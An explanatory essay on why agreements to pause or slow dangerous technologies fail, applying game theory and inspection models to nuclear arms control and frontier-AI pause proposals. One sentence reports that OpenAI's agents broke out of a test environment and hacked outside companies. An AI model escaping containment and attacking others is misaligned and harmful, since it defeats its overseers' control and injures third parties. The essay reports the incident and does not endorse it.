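# Why agreements to restrain dangerous technologies fail, and the suspicion that they lock in a lead

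## The two obstacles: the gain from cheating and the fear of a permanent lead

In a restraint agreement, rivals each limit, slow or stop work on a dangerous technology on condition that the others do the same. Governments have argued over such agreements for nuclear weapons since 1946. Researchers, companies and politicians have argued over them since 2023 for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some AI proposals are for a pause, which would temporarily stop work on more capable systems, and others are for a slowdown, which would let that work continue at a reduced pace. Rivals often say they would hold back if the others did, but they seldom do. Two common explanations are that each party would gain by secretly carrying on while the others stopped, and that each suspects the terms would make someone else's lead permanent or give away its own.

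Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes the choice from one AI lab's point of view. The company, which develops the Claude models, expected to slow or temporarily pause its work if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It also warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on during a pause could inherit the lead. If rivals promise to stop, the lab has to judge whether they mean it. Even if it knew that they did, on the simplest account of its interests it would do better to carry on.

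### Why racing wins in a single round

The simplest account is the prisoner's dilemma. Two labs, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The scores run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's score listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 (mutual restraint) | 1, 4 (A is left behind) |
| **A races** | 4, 1 (A's breakout) | 2, 2 (mutual race) |

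Defection means breaking a restraint agreement, openly or in secret, while others keep it. A lab gains the most if its defection ends in a breakout, a secret advance that gives it a decisive position before the others can respond.

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing gets A one more point either way, so A can decide without judging whether B is honest. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both restrained. Exchanging promises beforehand makes no difference, because promises don't change the payoffs.

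The prisoner's dilemma predates nuclear arms control treaties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in early 1950; Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to psychologists. In July 2026, Axios applied the name to both AI companies and countries in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, arguing that whoever slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

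Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, drew up almost the same table, but with 0 instead of 1 for the side that stops alone. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, which is all that matters in a single round. They built the table to represent the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive work), but they dispute its scores. They argue that a race makes catastrophe more likely for the winner too, and that the winner may not get to dominate anyone.

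### What changes when the rounds repeat

Labs and states deal with each other repeatedly, so a party that cheats now may suffer for it later. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives the next round relative to the present one. It is high if the party is patient and expects the relationship to last. Suppose each lab holds back until it sees the other race, then races in every later round.

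A lab that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A lab that cheats gets 4 once and 2 ever after, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the difference between the payoffs from a breakout and a mutual race. The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If a breakout were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would be 7/8. Even a high δ does not guarantee restraint. If each lab expects the other to race whatever happens, neither gains by stopping, so permanent racing remains possible at any value of δ.

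The condition rests on two assumptions that matter a great deal for AI. The first is that the other party sees the cheating after one round. If a lab can hide its work for *k* rounds, it collects 4 in each of them, and the requirement becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. With four hidden rounds δ must be at least 0.84, and with ten at least 0.93. The second assumption is that the injured party can still retaliate once it finds out. If the hidden work gives the cheater a position that nobody can contest, it goes on collecting 4, and no value of δ makes honesty the better choice. Restraint therefore depends on the response window, the time a party has to answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive.

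A model closer to the AI industry gives a similar result. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop their technology while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing themselves, and when the risk is high enough, only pacing is stable. The model includes no government to enforce restraint. But if a firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. The model also optimistically assumes that the firms share a correct estimate of the danger, while real developers disagree about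 it.

### When each side would rather restrain

If the top two scores in the table swap places, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and a breakout 3, each side wants restraint if the other is restrained, and races only for fear that the other will. This is an assurance game. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, takes it from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will cooperate. Skyrms, in *The Stag Hunt*, describes this as a tension between risk and mutual benefit.

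If A puts the chance that B restrains at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better bet once *p* exceeds one half. If the score for being left behind falls from 1 to −7, as it might for a state that feared subjugation, *p* has to exceed 90 per cent. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation the strongest force working against cooperation. A state that can survive being cheated may wait to see what its rival does, but one that a single betrayal could destroy will move first. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, trust is never enough, because a lab that is certain of its rival's restraint does best by exploiting it.

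Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends largely on how dangerous they think racing is. A disaster that would strike winner and loser alike can be represented by subtracting the same amount from every outcome in the first table in which anyone races. Once that amount exceeds one point, a breakout is worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work this out for two states racing towards superintelligence, assuming that a state which races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states race when they think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with what the winner gains, and both pause without needing any assurance when they think it would be ruinous. Between these extremes are a region of trust, where pausing depends on assurance,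 and a region where the state ahead prefers to pause but the state behind sees an opportunity and keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues judged that the room for a mutual halt was limited as of May 2026, but was growing as fear of losing control of AI spread.

In an assurance game, verification may be enough, because it lets each side establish that the other has stopped as agreed. Jervis expected inspection to help most where each side is already willing to stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, detection also has to lead to a penalty that outweighs the cheater's gain.

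States willing to restrain themselves can still frighten each other into a race. Jervis calls this the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbours, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Each side knows that its own arms are defensive, assumes that the other side knows it too, and so takes the other's build-up as proof of aggression. Some planners never consider restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, which recommended building after weighing what would follow if Britain built, if Russia built and if both did, but not if neither did.

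### Who gains from the terms

Even an agreement that everyone would keep can fail because of lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of a lead by the terms of an agreement or rule. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, separates this problem from cheating in the case of nuclear arms. He observes that much of the discussion concerns how to make a treaty enforceable, but that both sides must first be open to a deal, and each weighs the shared benefits against its wish for the best terms it can get.

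The first table doesn't show this because it gives both labs 3 for mutual restraint. Suppose instead that A is the leader, the party ahead when somebody proposes terms, and B is the follower. A freeze might be worth 3.5 to A. Permanent second place might be worth only 1.5 to B, which had hoped to catch up, and that is less than the 2 it expects from an open race. B will then refuse the freeze even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly. It would need different terms or some compensation to accept.

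The leader can have the opposite worry, that a slowdown would let others catch up. In the same document in which it offered to pause, Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers draw level. Restraint can be designed to let the gap close. In the pattern of pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study, once the firm ahead has gone as far beyond safety as it is willing to, it waits until either safety or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps racing. This meets the follower's objection to a permanent lead, but it does so by letting the gap close, which is what the leader fears.

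Both suspicions arise between states and between developers. Among states, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, assume that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second. Gordon Goldstein expresses the American worry in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, writing that China has shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to dull the US edge. Among developers, the followers are start-ups and makers of cheaper or freely downloadable models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports the charge that a pause would raise barriers to new entrants and so extend Anthropic's advantage. Li Yuhua's commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”*, makes the complaint about both states and developers. Its title likens the American slowdown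 proposals to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in Chinese history that concealed a plot against the guest. Li reports investors' fear that the giants will use safety thresholds to shut out latecomers, and warns that American industry standards could become the model for international rules that limit China's ability to catch up.

A single proposal can provoke both fears within days. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and urged Washington to tighten controls on chip exports to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, collected the reactions. The industry analyst Ma Jihua saw a leader trying to stay ahead, and said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said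 that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China. Neither man offered evidence about what a slowdown would do, and each assumed that the other country would carry on, so the fear of unfair terms was also a fear of cheating.

Even a proposal without terms can draw this response. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government only to help develop the tools for a future slowdown. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, critics replied both that China would not wait and that big companies were shutting out later competitors.

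People who study or negotiate restraint disagree about how much each obstacle matters. Some think the main problem is secret cheating, which inspection can solve. Others think that inspection thorough enough to prove compliance would reveal too much. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, as a way of keeping it behind, and India, Pakistan and China have since made the same objection to the terms of other agreements. In AI, some expect a slowdown to give a rival the lead, while others expect it to protect the leading developers. They disagree mostly about whether the side that cheats gains, whether others would find out in time, whether a pause preserves a lead, and which terms have persuaded suspicious parties to sign.

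## The view that secret cheating is the obstacle and inspection the remedy

Supporters of inspection believe that rivals often want the same limits but refuse them mainly because neither can check on the other. The idea goes back to Cold War nuclear strategists. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described the military relation between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Their definition of arms control, which Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes in full, lists the interests such enemies share in avoiding a war that neither seeks, keeping down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

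Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains why this was a bold claim. Even hardened cold warriors accepted that Washington and Moscow could negotiate about some things, but Schelling and Halperin located the common interest in military policy itself, where most people expected the sharpest conflict. They treated arms control as a part of defence policy, which a government could pursue with an enemy it still distrusted. Most supporters of disarmament at the time thought it would have to wait for better relations or would bring them about. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the same year, uses game theory to make the same point, that military preparations are not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

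Surprise attack was their main example. If whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage, a government that wants peace may still attack, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Both governments are safer when neither can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so each has a selfish reason to accept limits that bring this about. But limits are dangerous if the other side can secretly ignore them. Donald Brennan, who edited another book on arms control in 1961, wrote that arms control should remove more danger than its measures introduce. Inspection is supposed to reduce the danger they introduce by making a secret breakout less likely to succeed.

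### Labs that would stop if they could check

Anthropic reasons in much the same way about AI. The company wants the world to have the option of a pause because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. In June 2026 it wrote that its models could not yet do this, but that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was adding to its own software. A lab alarmed by this could pause alone straight away, but Anthropic argues that this would change which lab leads and accomplish much less than a joint pause.

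A joint pause would require several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic's offer to pause if others verifiably did so assumes that the labs already have a reason to stop but lack a way to know that the others have stopped.

Anthropic acknowledges that verification will be hard to achieve. Even detecting a violation, which is a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies, partly because the inputs have so many ordinary uses. Anthropic cites as a precedent the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. It says such regimes took decades to build, and that AI developers don't have that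 long. It also leaves open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Inspectors can't settle those questions, because they can only check compliance with terms that others have written.

The pledge requires nothing of the company until a verification system exists, and critics have questioned its motives. Fudan University noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale only days earlier. But staff at its competitors soon made a similar argument. In an open letter on 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees who petitioned Washington for the tools of a future slowdown wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that society might need to buy time, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted an American-backed international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace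 the frontier of automated AI development".

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced the letter and counted 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared. By 4 August there were more than 1,300, according to US congressman Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names some of the most senior signatories: Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. An early tally found 546 signatures from Anthropic (about a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive,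 Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent, and a lab that stays outside a joint pause is well placed to profit from it.

The signatories did not commit to anything by signing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause with support from a third party, not a pause itself. The Decoder pointed out that they disagreed with each other. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy was against stopping at all. They agreed only that competition kept the labs from slowing down, and that somebody had to build the means of slowing down together before the need became urgent.

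Labs do sometimes stop on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked outside companies, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. But OpenAI was responding to a failure in its own systems, which a lab has reasons to fix whatever its rivals do. Slowing down because of risks that the whole field creates is a different decision, since the lab alone gives up progress while everyone shares the benefit.

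### A draft treaty

The letter left the design of these tools to others. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. They want a halt that could last for decades.

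The proposed treaty would limit AI training, chips and research. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and anyone using more than 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owned more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, could keep them together only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025.

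The limits on research are the most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike them too. They include the limits because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of capability each year to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary consumer computers.

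The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its executive council, but the halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers could bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning countries that still refused. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips.

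The treaty is designed for governments that distrust each other. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which governments only declare their chips, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding some. The coalition would therefore have to search for undeclared chips. It would treat any unauthorised work above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, without having to prove intent. Its members would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the work by other means.

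Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would cede America's lead in AI, could expose sensitive information through inspection, and would hurt industry and financial markets. It would also create some openings for authoritarian abuse, though they think fewer than the present course would. They still favor it because they consider a race to superintelligence even more dangerous. A government that doubted this would see a large and certain loss in return for protection it did not think it needed.

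The treaty also compromises on the response window. It leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep benefiting from today's AI, but a country that withdrew could then resume training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others far longer to intervene.

Delay makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that once someone had trained AI able to automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones, which would require more invasive measures. Anthropic's figures on its own code, published seven months later, suggest that such AI is not far off.

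### How much inspection is enough

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that inspectors may not need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat. The paper uses a game in which two countries, a leader and a follower, consider pausing. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's comes first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

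Gan builds these numbers from assumptions about what is at stake. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them achieves a breakout. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Active development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

- Mutual restraint: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
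- Breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- Race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- Waiting while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspection both countries advance. In Gan's model, the leader then proposes an amount of monitoring. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each decides whether to pause or secretly advance without seeing the other's choice. If inspectors expose a secret advance within the response window, the country that paused restarts its programme and both end up with the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise, the cheat keeps its payoff of 3.2.

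Let *q* be the chance that inspectors expose a cheat in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*, while honesty is worth 2.5. Both countries have paid for the monitoring whatever they do, so its cost drops out of the comparison. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when

*q* ≥ (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 per cent.

Such a modest chance is enough because, compared with honest restraint, a cheat gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time.

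The length of the response window determines how much monitoring this takes. Suppose that inspectors' discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* per month while somebody is cheating. The chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and for this to reach 32 per cent,

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* ≈ 0.383/*w*.

With a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that rate, discovery takes about 31 months on average, far longer than the window. Inspection still deters, because a cheater can't rule out being discovered early.

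The upper bound comes from what the countries are willing to pay. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each of them. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay more than that, and

*m* ≤ 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

An agreement is possible when both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. With a 12-month window they are, because that much monitoring costs each country about 0.86 and leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing. If monitoring cost twice as much, each would pay for a monitoring level of at most 0.028, less than the 0.032 required, and the agreement would fail even though inspection worked. A window shorter than 6.9 months would also rule out an agreement, and Gan expects the window to shrink during a pause as compute grows.

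The result concerns incentives, and it offers limited protection against a country that cheats anyway. Such a country would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, inspectors would expose only about half of cheats in time. Those odds may satisfy a government that expects its rival to weigh costs and benefits as Gan's countries do, but they won't satisfy one that thinks a single successful breakout would destroy it.

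Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries accept inspection. If the leader expects the follower to cheat, it gets 1.0 for certain by advancing, while by pausing it gets 1.0 only if inspectors raise the alarm in time and 0.6 otherwise. Monitoring can make restraint worthwhile for a country that expects restraint from its rival, but the two countries still have to come to expect it of each other.

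All these figures depend on numbers that Gan made up to illustrate the argument, including the cost of monitoring. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The inspectors in the game never raise a false alarm. The cost of monitoring counts only resources, so a country in the game loses nothing by letting inspectors see its secrets.

### Getting great powers to commit

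Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project, which studies how states and companies govern digital technology, thinks that work on verification addresses the wrong problem. The group once promoted a neutral international organisation to establish who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that people knew well enough what such a body should do, but rival states would not commit to it. The group expects the same of any AI institution that requires members to share data and perhaps give up competitive advantages. It doubts that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would trust each other enough to stop, or to let foreigners inspect their most advanced systems. Even if inspectors reliably caught a large state cheating, the group sees no way for the others to make it comply. It also disputes the danger itself, and has published research against the claim that self-improving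 software will lead to an all-powerful AI.

Gan's game partly answers the problem of enforcement. The injured country can respond to cheating by restarting its own programme, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 for a breakout to 1.0 for a race. Nobody has to compel the cheat to stop, and both the United States and China could restart without anyone's permission. American officials approached nuclear verification in a similar way. A 1989 US government assessment, cited by Gan, dealt with START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two superpowers were then negotiating. It treated collecting information as only one part of the task, alongside judging whether a violation mattered and having countermeasures ready in time.

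The threat to restart has to be believable, however. In Gan's main example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Gan also considers a much more dangerous scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than join the race, and because the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. People who are more worried about AI can therefore threaten a race less convincingly, because they think it is more dangerous.

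Scher and colleagues face the same difficulty, because sanctions and disruption might stop a small state but are much harder to use against either of the two powers that run the coalition. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

The Internet Governance Project has the stronger case on getting states to commit in the first place. The countries in Gan's model are willing to pay for inspection largely because they believe a race makes catastrophe four times as likely as a pause does. Suppose a government put the risk at 10 per cent whatever anybody did. By Gan's formulas, restraint would still be worth 2.5 to it, but a breakout would be worth 3.7 and a race 1.9. Inspectors would then need a 67 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time, which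 takes 0.092 discoveries a month with a 12-month window. The government would pay for no more than 0.022. Better inspection technology could narrow that gap by lowering the price, but most of the gap comes from what the government believes about AI.

The end of the Cold War offers some support for the Project's scepticism. Jervis attributed the unprecedented progress in arms control under Mikhail Gorbachev more to political changes inside the Soviet Union than to technological breakthroughs and intellectual ingenuity. Those changes removed obstacles that had been enormous under earlier leaders.

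Even so, somebody needs to have a workable system ready in case minds change. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for carrying one out. And until Anthropic and the other labs have some way to check on each other, no one can find out whether they would keep a joint pause. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty is missing, and propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept sooner. The American think tank IFP has recommended that Washington take a step of this kind by using its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for managing the risks of rapid growth in AI capabilities.

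## The view that inspection gives away too much

Inspectors who can prove that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn how to defeat that country. Gan's game leaves out this risk. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states so seldom limit their arms.

They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for the shortage of agreements, can't be the whole problem, because governments would long ago have solved it with inspections. With enough inspectors in enough places, each side would see any cheating at once and respond, so neither would have to trust the other. The savings would be enormous, since the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

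Coe and Vaynman explain these failures by a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection good enough to prove compliance may also weaken the inspected party by revealing its secrets. For example, inspectors who visit a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack the base.

### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states in a dispute. State B can arm itself, and state A monitors B. (The results are similar when both can arm and monitor.) In each round, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring. If B accepts A's offer, it can then secretly try to arm.

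An attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, B reveals it to use its new strength in bargaining. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is low when B is closed, because A has only its spies and satellites, and higher when B is open.

Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either puts up with this or responds with an arms race or war. Under a deal, B doesn't arm, and A makes B better offers in return. If A catches B cheating, they go back to having no deal. Proposition 2 in the paper gives the condition for a deal in which B stays closed:

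δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − *k*

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. W is what B's position would be worth with the new weapons, and V is what it is worth without a deal. B gains W − V with probability λ and only in the next round, so the gain is multiplied by δ, the weight B gives that round. B also has to give up *k*.

The left side is what B risks. S is the surplus, which is the total the two states save by avoiding an arms race. It is also the most that A can offer B for good behaviour, since A would abandon a deal that left it worse off than no deal. B loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, and also if the attempt fails and A detects it.

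Suppose the dispute is worth 20 a round. With a discount factor δ of 0.8, its total value is 20/(1 − 0.8) = 100. An arms race would leave A with 58 and B with 30, and waste the remaining S = 12. New weapons would raise B's position to 90. An attempt to develop them uses up 6 and has a one-in-four chance of success.

- Temptation: 0.8 × 0.25 × (90 − 30) − 6 = 6
- Expected loss: 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75τ) × 12 = 2.4 + 7.2τ

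B keeps the deal if τ, the chance that A would catch a failed attempt, is at least 50 per cent. If A's satellites give it a 60 per cent chance, the two states can do without inspectors, but at 30 per cent the deal fails.

The condition helps explain which limits are easiest to agree on. Warships are large, slow to build and unlike merchant ships, so τ is high even when B is closed. Cyber weapons have none of these features. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a state that already has a hundred.

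### When inspectors see too much

If A cannot reliably tell from its own intelligence whether B is arming, B can let inspectors in. Suppose first that inspectors would learn only whether B was arming. B would then gladly admit them, and Coe and Vaynman show that some level of imperfect inspection would always support a deal, however tempting the weapons are and however slowly A can respond. In Gan's game, a short response window ruled out agreement because fast detection was expensive. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, treat the inspectors' budget as trivial beside the cost of an arms race, and without a deal B would be arming anyway.

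Suppose that what the inspectors see would help A in a war or an arms race. A will keep the deal only if it is worth at least as much as using that knowledge against B. B can throw the inspectors out and start arming. In the example, doing so is worth −6 + 0.8 × (0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 30) = 30 to B, so from the next round on the deal has to be worth at least 30/0.8 = 37.5 to B. That leaves at most 62.5 for A. If inspection raises A's prospects in a conflict from 58 to more than 62.5, A can't be relied on to keep the deal, and B won't let the inspectors in.

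The outcome depends on how much A learns in the process. Suppose A detects 30 per cent of failed attempts without inspectors, and each increase of 10 percentage points in detection shifts some military advantage from B to A.

| | Advantage shifted per 10 points | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few secrets near the weapons** | 0.75 | about 55% | 90% |
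| **Many secrets near the weapons** | 1.5 | about 64% | 60% |

The middle column is above 50 per cent because a stronger A concedes less to B under the deal, which makes new weapons more attractive to B. Any level of detection between 55 and 90 per cent can sustain the deal when few secrets are at stake, but no level can when there are many. Inspection strict enough to deter B would then reveal more than B can safely allow, so the two states race, although a deal would save them both money.

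Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where inspectors must visit many sites and where those sites hold other secrets. Factories that make nuclear explosive material are few, large and hard to disguise. Turning the material into bombs is quick and could happen at any military base, so a ban on that step would require inspectors to visit many more sensitive sites. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from inspections than one whose government runs the factories and conceals the state of its economy.

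### Secrets in three arms races

In the model, a state may refuse inspectors even when it has no cheating to hide. Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence had missed so much before that only very intrusive inspection would have satisfied Washington. But the agency that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security.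 American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq is an extreme case, however, since few inspecting powers are also trying to overthrow the government they inspect.

Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections because they would have revealed how low its military stores had run. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". France wanted inspectors to verify any limits on land and air forces, because it had to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. Allied supervision of Germany after 1918 had shown that such inspection could work. But Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain could do to keep that promise. The powers did limit battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty and its successor, but spies and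 newspapers could count those without formal inspections.

Both superpowers saw the problem early in the Cold War. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA observed that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide anything, but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union raised the same difficulty at the United Nations in 1959, though that year it accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets. The United States usually demanded more inspection than the Soviet Union would allow, but Coe and Vaynman record in their appendix that it sometimes proposed inspections it would have thought unsafe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. When American officials debated a chemical weapons treaty in 1984, the intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department all opposed opening every government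 site to challenge inspections.

Coe and Vaynman also compare two similar proposals. In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of nuclear missiles and bombers, with inspectors on the ground. Neither government really wanted the inspectors, and the talks failed. By 1972 satellites could count missile silos and submarines, and the two countries limited both in the SALT I agreement, without inspectors. This fits the model, but the two cases also differed in other ways. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse. By 1972 it was also easier to tell military missiles from space rockets, which had once used the same boosters and launch sites.

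Another explanation for such failures is domestic politics, because American hawks and doves disagreed about how much inspection was enough. Coe and Vaynman reply that, without the trade-off, both governments could have accepted as much inspection as the most suspicious hawk demanded.

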